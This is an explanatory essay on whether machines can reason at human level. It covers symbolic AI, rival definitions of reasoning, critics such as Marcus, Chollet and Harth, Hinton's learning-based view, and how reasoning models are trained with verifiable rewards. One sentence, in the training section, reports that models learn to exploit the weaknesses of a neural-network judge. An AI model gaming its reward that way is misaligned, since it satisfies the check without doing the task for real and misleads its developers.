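# Whether machines can reason at human level, and whether reasoning arrives later than other abilities

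## What counts as reasoning, and the three questions in dispute

Reasoning is drawing conclusions through several steps, each of which depends on earlier ones. A person reasons when she proves a theorem, or works out from a timetable whether she can still catch the last train. Researchers in artificial intelligence have tried to build machines that reason since the 1950s, and they still disagree about whether a machine can do it as well as a person and when the ability should arrive. Many expected machines to see, recognise patterns and act long before they could reason, while others expected roughly the reverse. They disagree partly about facts, but much of the disagreement persists because people mean different things by "reasoning" and "human level".

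The expectation that reasoning would come last grew out of a reversal in the field's history. The early decades belonged to symbolic AI, in which programs reason by applying hand-written rules to explicit facts. Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell and Herbert Simon built in the mid-1950s, proved mathematical theorems, and The American Spectator's *The Thinking Machines That Weren't* quotes Simon's boast that they had "invented a thinking machine". Other symbolic programs played draughts and chess, but none could reliably tell a cat from a dog in a photograph. The approach fell out of favour by the late 1980s, and Lawrence and Maasch's *Position* (2025) lists the causes: the market for specialised AI hardware collapsed, programs that stored expert knowledge as rules failed to scale, and the American defence research agency DARPA cut its funding. From about 2012, deep learning, which trains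 many-layered neural networks on large collections of examples, produced systems that could recognise faces and speech but seemed unable to reason through more than a step or two. People who entered the field in those years saw perception working and reasoning missing, so they concluded that reasoning was harder. The older record had led the roboticist Hans Moravec to the opposite view. Research habits reinforced the divide, and Wang's *A Unified Model of Reasoning and Learning* (2021) traces how the field came to treat reasoning and learning as separate subjects.

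### Possibility, method and order

Someone who says that machines cannot reason like people may be making any of three claims.

The broadest question is whether any machine, however it is built, could reason at human level. People who answer yes usually point to the brain, a physical system that already does. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert calls human intelligence the "existence proof" that has motivated decades of work (*The rise of reasoning machines*, Interconnects, 2025).

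A narrower question is whether neural networks trained by current methods can reach human-level reasoning. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which Lawrence and Maasch cite, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human abilities. These respondents could still believe that some other design would succeed, or that current methods will achieve human-level reasoning but fall short on something else, since reasoning is only one part of general intelligence.

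Another question is whether machines acquire reasoning before or after sight, movement and everyday practical sense. Two people can agree that neural networks will one day reason as well as any expert and still disagree about whether a robot will be able to clear a dinner table by then. The answer depends on which machines one counts, since theorem proving came decades before useful vision in the history of AI as a whole, but vision came first among neural networks.

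Evidence about one of these claims often has little bearing on the others. A theorem prover with hand-written rules shows that a machine can carry out long deductions, but it does not help settle the dispute about neural networks. A language model's failure on a puzzle is evidence against that model, and perhaps against its method, but very weak evidence against machines in general.

### The machines under discussion

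A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights. Training adjusts these weights gradually to improve the network's outputs, so nobody writes them by hand.

Language models read and write text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. Current models are transformers, a kind of neural network that dates from 2017 and passes each token through a fixed number of layers. The model produces a probability for every possible next token, the surrounding software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. Developers first train a "base model" to predict the next token in huge amounts of human writing and then train it further, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in a passage quoted in New Savanna's *What's going on inside so-called "reasoning model" LLMs* (2025).

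A chain of thought is the intermediate text a model writes before its final answer. In 2022, researchers found that models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when they were shown examples of written-out working, or simply asked to think step by step (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, 2026). *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the benefit by the network's fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations it can perform in sequence in one pass. Writing text lets the model record a partial result and continue from it.

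Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained, largely by rewarding correct answers, to write a long chain of thought before answering. The first was OpenAI's o1, released in 2024. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems* reports that during 2025 this went from something users had to request to the default in most new models.

A verifier is anything that can show reliably and with little effort whether an answer is right. A suite of tests is often enough for computer code. Mathematical proofs can be written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them line by line. Legal opinions and business plans have no such check.

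A model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it a task, manages its memory and passes on its actions. The harness makes the claim about method harder to test. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI planning researcher at Arizona State University, told Quanta Magazine that the best systems succeed partly because ordinary software guides the model and checks its output. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on the proof checker Lean. If such a system proves a theorem, a defender of symbolic AI can argue that the symbolic software deserves part of the credit. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that his company's best-known proof of 2026 involved no outside checker, which would make it a better test of the neural network alone.

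### Rival definitions

Huang and Chang's survey, *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), distinguishes deductive reasoning, where true premises guarantee the conclusion, from inductive reasoning, where observations only support it. Huang and Chang also found no clear definition of what reasoning in a language model entails, though several people have since offered one.

The strictest comes from logic. From "if P then Q" together with P, one may conclude Q whatever P and Q are about, and *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) therefore describes reasoning founded in formal logic as "content neutral". Lawrence and Maasch (2026), in *Position*, the conference version of their paper, now subtitled *Reasoning is a Learnable Rule-Based Process*, extend this idea to machines of every kind. In the notation of the earlier version, a reasoner at step t has beliefs B(t), evidence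 E(t) and a set of rules R(t), and it gets its next beliefs by applying one of the rules:

B(t+1) = r(B(t), E(t+1)), where r is a rule in R(t).

A step is valid if and only if it arises in this way, and the machine must execute the rule exactly every time. A valid step is also sound if its premises are true. The machine can pick its rule by any method, even at random, without affecting validity. It may also learn its rules from data, so the definition does not exclude neural networks, though Lawrence and Maasch take no position on whether present reasoning models satisfy it. They do insist that a right answer alone does not prove that a system is reasoning. They call a system that produces reasoning-like output without a valid mechanism a "reasoning zombie".

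Valaris says in *What Reasoning Might Be* that most philosophers who write about reasoning also picture it as rule-following. He thinks they are wrong, because reasoning has to reflect the reasoner's own take on her evidence, and the rule-following model seems ill-suited to that.

Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning as a search. The machine moves from one intermediate state to the next, and what it has found so far determines both its next step and when it stops, so a procedure with a fixed number of steps does not qualify. Lawrence and Maasch reply that search is a good way to find a line of reasoning but is not the reasoning itself, and they quote Simon's remark that search is about discovery and reasoning is about proof.

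Lambert's definition, which he credits to the researcher Ross Taylor, is much looser and does not require exactness: "the process of drawing conclusions by generating inferences from observations." He argues that a model reasons because the steps it writes help solve real tasks. He compares human reasoning to birds' flapping wings, which inspired early inventors of aircraft to copy them, although the machine that finally flew worked differently.

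A purely behavioural standard ignores the process. Alan Turing's "imitation game" of 1950, as Erika Johnson of UC San Diego describes it, tested whether a machine could pass as human in a text conversation. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues, applies a standard of this kind to general intelligence. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent AI systems already exist.

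### One puzzle, four machines

Mitchell (2025), in *Artificial intelligence learns to reason*, uses a small problem: Julia has two sisters and one brother, Martin. How many sisters does Martin have? One can picture the family, three girls and a boy, and count the girls, or notice that a boy has one more sister than each girl in his family does. Both methods give three.

Suppose four machines all print "three". The first is a symbolic program that counts the girls and applies the rule that a boy's sisters are all the girls in his family. The second prints "three" for any input. The third and fourth are language models. The third's training text included this puzzle, and the model repeats the answer given there. The fourth writes out the family, counts the girls, and then answers, and it gets 19 of every 20 such puzzles right.

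| Machine | Exact rules (Lawrence and Maasch) | Inference from observations (Lambert) | Behaviour alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic program | Reasons | Reasons | Passes here, fails at ordinary conversation |
| Always prints "three" | Reasons, but trivially | Does not reason: the output ignores the question | Passes here, fails on the next question |
| Repeats a remembered answer | Doubtful | Does not reason: it infers nothing | Passes until someone alters the puzzle |
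| Writes steps, right 19 times in 20 | Not shown to reason | Reasons, imperfectly | Passes if people err as often |

The second row follows Lawrence and Maasch, who give the example of a program that answers "4" to every query and concede that it meets their standard vacuously. The third row is a bigger problem for them. They list memorisation among the things that only look like reasoning, yet a program that looks up a stored answer without error is also applying a rule exactly. They respond by requiring soundness, and some fit to the task, wherever the reasoning is supposed to be useful. Even the symbolic program needs this requirement. If Julia and Martin share only a mother, and one of Julia's sisters is her father's daughter by another marriage, the derivation is still valid, but the answer is wrong.

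Whether a test question requires reasoning also depends on what a model has seen before, because the model may remember the answer. Nwadike and colleagues observe that a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain type may have to reason through the fourth, while a model that has seen ten thousand can answer the next by association.

Researchers disagree about whether a model's process matters if its answer is right. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to talk about what the models can do. Mitchell wants "the right answer for the right reason", because otherwise nobody knows when to trust the next one. Both have a point, but they have different ranges of questions in mind. When a verifier can check the answer, a mistake does little harm and the process can stay obscure. When there is no verifier, or the question is unlike anything in the tests, past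 successes are weak evidence, and a machine known to apply its rules exactly would be much more valuable.

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, proposes two measures of how far a model falls short of exactness. The first, ε, is the largest shift in the model's next-token probabilities when the puzzle is changed without altering its logic, for example by renaming Julia and Martin. The second, δ, is how far the model's probability for a conclusion falls below certainty when the premises entail that conclusion. An ideal theorem prover would score zero on both. Training does not guarantee that a language model will do the same, and Højer concludes that language models perform statistical inference and do not reason.

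People would fail a test of human-level reasoning that required exactness. They make mistakes in long sums, and irrelevant wording sways them. Lambert recalls writing out half-remembered procedures in examinations to collect partial credit. Lawrence and Maasch make no claims about human minds, so this objection doesn't refute their definition, but they are describing an ideal for reliable machines. A comparison with people has to allow the machine roughly the errors that people make.

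### What human level can mean

A claim that a machine has reached human level is incomplete unless it specifies which people the machine is compared with and on what kind of task. Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard and defines on-the-spot reasoning as solving novel problems without relying only on learned patterns. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing tests lack robust comparisons with human performance. As *Gubernaut* (2026) summarises it, the paper proposes dividing general intelligence into ten faculties, collecting human results for each, and placing the machine within the human distribution. The resulting profile could show a machine above nearly everyone on one faculty and below the average on another.

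In mathematics, whether machines reason at human level depends on which humans they are compared with. In 2025 reasoning models reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's strongest school students. Most adults could not solve a single problem on that exam, so the models have met the standard of the average adult on hard written mathematics. Working mathematicians are a higher standard. Quanta Magazine reports that in May 2026 a general-purpose model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question that specialists had not solved. That result doesn't establish whether the model could do the rest of a leading mathematician's job, which includes deciding over many years which questions deserve the effort. The magazine also describes experiments in which reasoning models failed at tasks although they had both the necessary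 algorithm and the computing budget to run it. How far such failures persist in the newest models is in dispute, but a model can clearly outperform experts on one task and do poorly on an easier one.

The length of a task also matters. The problem about Martin's sisters takes a person a few seconds, an Olympiad problem takes an hour or more, and a research programme can take a decade. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in time needed by a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model that completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person one hour, and fewer of the longer ones, has a time horizon of one hour, even if the model itself needs only two minutes. Its time horizon is shorter at a stricter success rate, such as 80%.

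The measure is especially limited for reasoning because it counts hours without capturing how much the steps depend on each other. Someone can spend four hours copying addresses into a database, and almost no entry will depend on the one before. In a four-hour proof, a mistake in the first ten minutes can invalidate everything that follows.

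## The case that reasoning is a separate problem and will come late

People who expect machines to reason late usually start from what deep learning could and could not do in the 2010s. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Perception is pattern matching. To recognise a cat is to notice that a picture resembles earlier pictures of cats.
2. Reasoning needs something else, because a rule has to work on cases that resemble nothing the reasoner has met.
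3. Networks trained on examples acquire only pattern matching, however large they grow.
4. Machines will therefore reason at human level only after somebody finds a new idea, and until then they will see and recognise much better than they reason.

The argument concludes that reasoning will come after other abilities, but not how long after. To show that it will come late, the argument must also assume that the new idea reasoning requires will be hard to find, and most versions leave this assumption unstated. The versions also differ on what machines are missing, so a machine could meet one critic's requirement and still fail another's.

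### Systematicity

The oldest version of this case is about the human mind. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, which attacked connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a neural network. They began with a property they called systematicity. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A tourist with a phrase book might memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not know how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like that, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were prepared to bet that animals don't either. If you can teach a creature to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle, they thought, you can also teach it to choose the one where the triangle is larger than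 the square.

A symbolic system has this property automatically. It stores the thought as loves(John, girl), which a general rule builds from separate parts, so a system that can form this expression can also form loves(girl, John). A 1980s network might represent the same thought with one unit for "John as the one who loves" and another for "the girl as the one loved". Neither shares any part with the unit for "John as the one loved", and a network could easily have some of these units without the others.

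Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge was about whether networks can explain systematicity, not whether they can behave systematically. They accepted that a network could implement a symbolic system, but held that the explanation would then lie in the symbols. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language of only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A list of the four would produce perfect behaviour without explaining why every speaker has all of them. Predicting what machines will fail to do requires a further assumption, that networks without built-in symbolic structure will show gaps in their behaviour.

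Researchers can test that addition. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported in *Nature* in 2023 that a small transformer had met the challenge. They trained it on many artificial languages in which some made-up words stand for coloured discs and others for operations, such as repeating the previous disc three times. The model had to work out each new language from a few examples in its input. Goodale and Mascarenhas then tried 100 random strings on the best-performing version. It got 51 right under every assignment of words to colours and 25 wrong under every assignment. Its training had covered only rules that produce two to eight discs, and it could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or even once. Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained a new model without any rules of length four. It saw shorter and longer rules but could not reliably learn to repeat a disc four times.

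These failures are bad, but they come from one small network trained on one kind of task. GPT-4, the only large language model in the comparison, dates from 2023 and scored 58% in Lake and Baroni's own tests. Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on their new strings, though they strongly suspect that people would do better. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) concludes that networks still trail people at combining familiar parts in new ways, but that the gap is "smaller than ever before" and people are imperfect at it too. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) maintains in its subtitle that networks still have no human-like version of this ability.

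### Binding a variable

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and probably the best-known critic of deep learning, is more concrete about what is missing. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he says that nearly all software uses variables, the values they can take, the "binding" of a variable to a value, and operations that work on whatever value the variable has.

His paper *Deep Learning* (2018) illustrates this with an invented word, "schmister", meaning a sister older than 10 and younger than 21. If a friend's sister is 15, a program binds the variable *age* to 15, checks that 10 < 15 < 21, and answers yes. If the sister is 40, it binds *age* to 40 and answers no. The rule works even for ages the program has never processed. A person who hears the definition once can apply it to any family, without needing thousands of labelled examples.

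Marcus contrasts this with a simple network that learns to copy four-digit binary numbers. Its training examples are all even, so they end in 0: 0010 gives 0010, and 1000 gives 1000. The network then copies new even numbers such as 0110 correctly, but given the odd number 1111, it typically outputs 1110.

This happens because training adjusts a weight in proportion to the signal that passes through it. The last input digit was always 0, so the weights leading from it never changed. The last output should always have been 0, so that unit learned to stay at 0, and what the other units had learned about copying did not carry over to it. The network can interpolate, or blend the answers to similar cases, for 0110 because that number lies among the training examples, but 1111 lies outside them. Marcus reports that adding more layers or using larger ones did not help.

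He also concedes that the result depends on how the designer sets up the problem. Image networks usually apply the same detectors across the whole picture, so what they learn about a circle in one corner carries over to the others. Transformers also use the same weights for every token. The copying example therefore shows that training on examples can fail to produce a general rule, but not that it always fails.

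Infants seem to learn abstract patterns from very little data. In an experiment that Marcus and his colleagues published in 1999, seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to syllables in patterns such as "la ta ta" and then recognised the same pattern in new syllables. Marcus concludes that people have some machinery for symbols, and that AI needs it too. In Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018), he proposes keeping deep learning as "a tool for perceptual classification" and combining it with symbolic software that handles abstract reasoning.

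### Fast and slow thinking

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, uses a distinction from psychology to make a version of this case. System 1 is fast, habitual and mostly unconscious, as when someone recognises a friend's face. System 2 is slow and attentive, as when someone plans a route around a closed road. At an AI conference in New York in 2020, Bengio compared the results of deep learning to System 1 and said he wanted to build systems capable of System 2.

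In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, Goyal and Bengio (2020) look for assumptions that designers could build into a network to encourage this slower kind of thought. Bengio suggested having the network track a small number of high-level facts. It would then record whether a person is wearing glasses as a single yes or no instead of as many pixels. This is close to Marcus's variables, but Bengio wanted to extend deep learning rather than attach a symbolic program to it, so his requirement is easier to meet. A reasoning model's chain of thought is already something like slow thinking, although nobody gave the model the structures Bengio had in mind.

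Andrew Ng, who had led AI groups at Google and Baidu, gave managers a rule of thumb in Harvard Business School Publishing's *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Now* (2016). He wrote that AI can probably automate, now or soon, any mental work that takes most people "less than one second of thought". His examples include watching security video for suspicious behaviour and judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian.

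Ng's rule doesn't cover slower tasks, so it supports the case for late reasoning only if one adds the converse, that tasks needing longer thought will resist automation. Marcus thought even the original rule was too optimistic, and in Nautilus he used it as an example of how people oversold deep learning. He had some evidence from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. When he prompted it with a problem in which six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join, it gave the number of frogs as seventeen.

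The success of reasoning models on hour-long Olympiad problems shows that the converse is false. One could still say that each pass through the network resembles a second of thought, and that the chain of thought links thousands of passes. The rule might then hold for each pass, but it would no longer limit what the whole system can do.

### A store that interpolates

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, describes a trained network in *Deep Learning with Python* as a large curve fitted to data. He compares the curve to a database that stores facts and small procedures. A prompt retrieves something from it, and the network can blend neighbouring entries, for example by explaining in the style of a pirate how to sort a list. The database is static because the weights stop changing when training ends.

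Chollet thinks such a curve suits perception but fits step-by-step logic badly. Perception mostly varies smoothly, since a slightly different picture of a beetle is still a picture of a beetle. Arithmetic is less smooth, since adding 1 to 4,998 changes only the last digit, but adding 1 to 4,999 changes every digit. A network that guesses by blending similar sums will often be right and sometimes wrong, because it has not learned the procedure for carrying. Chollet also says that a network that has learned, with difficulty, to sort five numbers needs retraining to sort ten, while a few lines of ordinary code can sort a list of any length.

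Two kinds of abstraction underlie this contrast. One groups things by how similar they are and produces prototypes, such as a typical beetle. The other finds exactly the same structure in different things, as a programmer does when she notices that two functions perform the same steps and replaces them with one. Chollet says deep learning can form prototypes but has "basically no ability" to find shared structure. In his view, it cannot recombine what it has stored into a new procedure for a new situation. As a remedy, he favours program synthesis, in which software searches for a short program that fits a few examples, with a neural network suggesting where to look.

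Chollet's evidence is uneven. Soon after its release, ChatGPT would answer that ten kilos of steel and one kilo of feathers weigh the same, which looks like retrieval, because its training data so often contained the trick question with equal weights. But his account of addition describes a network that answers in one go, and a model can get around the difficulty by writing out each column and its carry. He also allows that one could embed discrete programs in a smooth curve "to an extent".

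### Harth's generator and assessor

Rafael Harth tried to turn the argument into a forecast in *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* (Harth, 2025), posted on the forum LessWrong in February 2025, shortly after reasoning models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had raised expectations. He divides intellectual work between a thought generator, which unconsciously produces ideas, and a thought assessor, which consciously examines them. He thinks language models have a generator that is now superhuman but no specialised assessor. In his view, most tests don't reveal this because they mainly measure generation, and he recalls that on his last IQ test he mostly either got an answer immediately or not at all.

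The assessor matters for what he calls sequential reasoning, in which each step depends on earlier ones. He illustrates it with a puzzle in which seven cards lie in a circle, each with a number on it. Each of four adjacent cards sits between two cards with the same number, and each of the other three sits between two cards with different numbers. What could the numbers be?

Most people first think of making all the numbers equal, but then all seven cards have matching neighbours. A better approach is to number the cards 1 to 7 and let cards 2, 3, 4 and 5 be the four with matching neighbours. Then:

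- card 2 requires card 1 = card 3
- card 3 requires card 2 = card 4
- card 4 requires card 3 = card 5
- card 5 requires card 4 = card 6

Cards 1, 3 and 5 therefore show one number, x, and cards 2, 4 and 6 show another, y. Card 7 shows a number z, which gives the circle x-y-x-y-x-y-z. Card 6 has neighbours x and z, card 7 has y and x, and card 1 has z and y. The two numbers in each pair must differ, so x, y and z are three different numbers, for example 0-1-0-1-0-1-2.

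Harth gave the puzzle to successive models. In April 2023, GPT-4 guessed immediately and was wrong. After an update that June, it wrote out a chain of reasoning but was still usually wrong. DeepSeek's ordinary model checked its conclusions and started again when they failed. It found the key idea several times but then submitted a wrong answer. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, solved the puzzle. Harth accepts that a generator can, in principle, do any sequential reasoning by reading its own earlier output, but he questions how many steps it can complete before a mistake spoils the chain.

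He also divides sequential reasoning into three types. Type A is sequential reasoning of any kind, including the card puzzle. Type B is the part of A whose results are hard to verify, such as choosing a quiet chess move without an engine. Type C, which he considers the hardest part of B, is inventing a concept that makes a problem easier to think about, as nutritionists did with dietary fibre. He thought the models of early 2025 could do a little of A, were arguably worse at B, and might not be capable of C.

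Harth based his forecast on an imagined scale of consecutive reasoning steps. He put o3 and DeepSeek at about four, but admitted that he had made the numbers up. He argued that AGI would have to outdo what a smart person can work out in ten years, which takes many steps. He therefore expected AGI to take more than ten years even without unforeseen obstacles: "Maybe 15 years, I don't know." He expected models to gain perhaps one more reliable step every so many months, with no regular doubling. He conceded that his central distinction was underspecified and had a weak basis.

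Steven Byrnes, whom Harth credits with the idea behind the three types, also argues that language models got their concepts ready-made from people. A child learns addition, then multiplication, then the distributive law, and each depends on the ones before. People developed these concepts over centuries, and the models got them from training text. Byrnes doubts that the models could have developed them on their own, and doesn't expect them to without a change of paradigm. Harth's example is a two-sentence proof by GPT-4o about abelian groups, a standard object in algebra. The proof is short because it cites powerful concepts, and Harth reckons that the model inherited 99% of the work.

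Mathematicians, like models, inherit most of their concepts, and no single person built arithmetic. If "human level" means the level of an individual expert, Byrnes's standard is too high, because he compares one model with a whole civilisation. But he is right that citing a concept is different from inventing one, and some experts do invent concepts.

Other commenters mostly disputed the timing. One saw little difference between three steps of reasoning and a thousand. Developers could run a model many times, find which ways of breaking up a problem lead to correct answers, and train it to prefer those. The missing assessor might then be a single trick that a model can learn. Harth had raised this possibility himself, and he agreed that the dispute depended on how much specialised machinery the brain has for assessing thoughts. He thinks it has a lot, and his critics think it has little.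 Another commenter asked why companies with billions to spend would fail to build this one ability once they had identified it as the obstacle. Harth's view is supported by a theory of the brain but little direct evidence. The proposed training works best when someone can check the answers, so the objection is much stronger for type A than for B or C.

### Predictions and revisions

Only some of these claims expose their holders to being wrong by a certain date.

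| Version | Dated? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fodor and Pylyshyn: systematicity | No | People or animals with the gaps of a phrase book; a machine's success would not be enough |
| Marcus: variables and rules | Loosely: "within a few years" of 2020, many would wonder why deep learning had avoided symbols | Robust reasoning by a network with no symbolic machinery |
| Goyal and Bengio: System 2 | No | Little, since they describe a gap as of 2020 |
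| Ng: one second of thought | "Now or in the near future", for quick tasks only | Quick tasks that stay out of reach; the converse has already failed |
| Chollet: static store | No | A fixed network that solves truly new puzzles without searching or adapting |
| Harth: missing assessor | Yes: AGI probably not before February 2035 | AGI before then, or a sudden jump in the number of reliable steps |
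| Byrnes: inherited concepts | No | A language model that builds a tower of new concepts without a change of paradigm |

Chollet has revised his view the most. He has pointed to the limits of deep learning since 2017, and he designed the ARC-AGI puzzles so that memorised answers would not help. When OpenAI's o3 passed the nominal human score on the original set in December 2024, he recognised "signs of genuine fluid intelligence", meaning the ability to handle new situations. He attributes the result to search and adaptation during the test rather than to more stored knowledge. He objects that o3 needed more than $20,000 of computing per puzzle for its best score and still failed some puzzles that people find easy. He still holds that a static network cannot reason, but he no longer applies that claim to every system built around one.

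Marcus has conceded much less. In 2018 he reprinted his 2012 claim that deep learning had no obvious way to perform logical inference, and said he stood by it. Two years later he wrote that systems without explicit internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2". Models that earn Olympiad medals can solve much harder problems than the one about frogs on a log. Systems that rely on a proof checker fit his argument, but a model that succeeds without one is hard for him to explain.

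LeCun has different doubts, and he never agreed with Marcus's remedy. In 2015 he, Bengio and Hinton called for replacing rule-based manipulation of symbols with operations on large vectors (lists of numbers). In 2020 he complained that networks needed too many labelled examples, and proposed that they learn by filling in missing parts of their data. He said this already worked well for language but not yet for vision. That is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if reasoning came late.

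How much reasoning models weaken the argument depends on what counts as a new idea. They are still transformers, but they have had further training. If that training is the awaited new idea, the third premise can still be true, but the wait was short, since o1 appeared less than two years after ChatGPT. If the training is not a new idea, then ordinary networks trained on examples can learn to reason, and the third premise is false. A defender can avoid both conclusions by denying that these models reason, or by arguing, as Harth does, that they have so far managed only the easiest kind of reasoning.

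## The case that reasoning grows out of the same learning as everything else

Geoffrey Hinton agrees with many of the sceptics that machines had to learn to see before they could reason. Unlike them, he thinks a network that has learned to recognise things and use language needs no separate machinery for reasoning, because more of the same learning will produce it.

In *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast interview with Yascha Mounk, Hinton said that symbolic AI had tackled problems in the wrong order. Its founders tried to build deliberate logical thought, the ability that most separates people from other animals, before solving perception, intuition and analogy. Hinton wanted to start with what many animals can do and "worry about reasoning later".

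The learning he has in mind works by small corrections. A network is given a picture of a bird and puts the probability that it is one at 55%. A method called backpropagation then calculates, for every weight at once, whether a slight increase or decrease would improve the answer. After the weights are adjusted, the network might give 55.001%. Over millions of pictures, its early layers come to detect edges, and later layers detect beaks, eyes and heads. The same method can train a network on language, with the next word in place of the label "bird". Nobody has to label the text by hand, as people did with the pictures, because every document already contains its own next words.

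Hinton also thinks that one kind of reasoning, analogy, is easy for such networks. In On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, a 2023 interview, Brooke Gladstone asked him about Moravec's observation that reasoning is easy for computers and perception is hard. He replied that this was true of symbolic AI, but that analogies are "particularly easy" for large networks. A network turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers that captures many of the word's properties. Vectors can be alike in some respects and not others, whereas symbols can only be the same or different. His example was ChatGPT's account of losing a sock in the dryer, written in the style of the Declaration of Independence, in which socks received their inalienable rights from their manufacturer, as people do from their Creator.

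This is a good analogy, but finding it does not require a chain of dependent steps. Hinton conceded in the same interview that chatbots were not so good at explicit reasoning, and added that people are bad at it too.

### Whether symbols have to be built in

The philosopher Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun described the underlying disagreement in *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, written in the period of GPT-3, before reasoning models existed. They say both sides accept that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols by strict rules, for example to distinguish (3 − 2) − 1, which is 0, from 3 − (2 − 1), which is 2. The two sides disagree about whether designers must build in this ability or a network can learn it.

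Gary Marcus belongs to the nativist tradition in psychology, which holds that people are born with mental machinery for symbols. Empiricists think that people invented words, maps and numerals to coordinate with each other, and that children learn to use symbols through a general ability to learn. If the empiricists are right, a neural network could also learn to use symbols from examples.

The two sides interpret the same mistakes differently. When the image generator DALL-E was asked to draw a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel, it sometimes drew a pink beagle, or put the harness on the squirrel. Marcus treats symbolic reasoning as all or nothing, so he concludes from such mistakes that the system has none. Someone who thinks it comes in degrees would conclude that the system has learned part of the skill. Browning and LeCun favour the second interpretation, and point out that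 critics have declared an obstacle insurmountable several times since the 1960s, and that AI later overcame each one.

That record is a reason for caution about the next wall, but it doesn't rule one out. Browning and LeCun didn't think existing methods were enough either. They dismissed the idea that bigger models alone, or reinforcement learning alone, could produce human-like intelligence. They claimed only that a network can learn to handle symbols, which implies that better training should make its errors rarer without a symbolic module.

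### What predicting text rewards

Hinton argues that a model has to understand a question to predict the first word of its answer well. In his example, a table of common phrases is enough to predict "chips" after "fish and", but such a table is no use for answering a question that nobody has asked in quite that form.

The same argument applies to reasoning. Suppose a text compares the heights of ten people in pairs and ends with "so the shortest is". Ten people can be ordered by height in more than 3.6 million ways, so a network could hardly store them all, but one procedure for following the comparisons works for every order. The internet contains many proofs, legal arguments and diagnoses in which the next word depends on earlier steps in this way. Training on them favours any change to the weights that makes such words easier to predict, including changes that implement the procedure.

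Training a network to predict text rewards reasoning but doesn't guarantee it, because the network can also rely on shortcuts. When a passage compares people's heights, for example, the network might learn that the last person mentioned is usually the shortest, along with a few thousand other rules that are right most of the time. People once expected a machine to need human-like strategy to play chess well, but chess programs won without it. Long inferences are also rare in ordinary text, so a model that gets them wrong loses little accuracy overall.

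Hinton told Mounk that a system could improve further by generating its own training data. The game program AlphaZero has one network that judges positions and another that suggests moves. The program plays out what would follow a suggested move, and if the result is repeatedly a loss, training corrects the network that suggested it. In this way, slow, step-by-step calculation improves fast intuition. Hinton thinks this works very well in closed worlds such as games, and that mathematics is closed in a similar way. For example, a five-year-old who thinks there is a biggest number can discover the mistake without a teacher by adding one to it.

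### How developers make a reasoning model

The first stage is pretraining on next-token prediction, which produces the base model. Given a question, a base model continues the text plausibly but may not answer the question.

Step-by-step prompting, which came next in 2022, improved answers without changing any weights, so pretraining must already have produced some ability to work in steps. Developers then trained models on written solutions, many of them written by people. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, argues that such solutions are hard to produce in large numbers and tie the model to human ways of solving problems.

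The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which makes a model's answers more likely when an automatic check marks them correct. DeepSeek had the model attempt a question 16 times, writing a chain of thought and then an answer each time. Software compared the final number with the known answer, or ran the model's code against tests. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes the reward as 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek added a small rule about format, but nothing scored the reasoning. The company chose not to use a second neural network as the judge, because it had found that models learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses.

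The software then compares each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the mean reward is 2/8, or 0.25. The two right answers are 0.75 above the mean and the six wrong ones are 0.25 below it, so the average squared distance is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages and within limits on how much the model may change at once.

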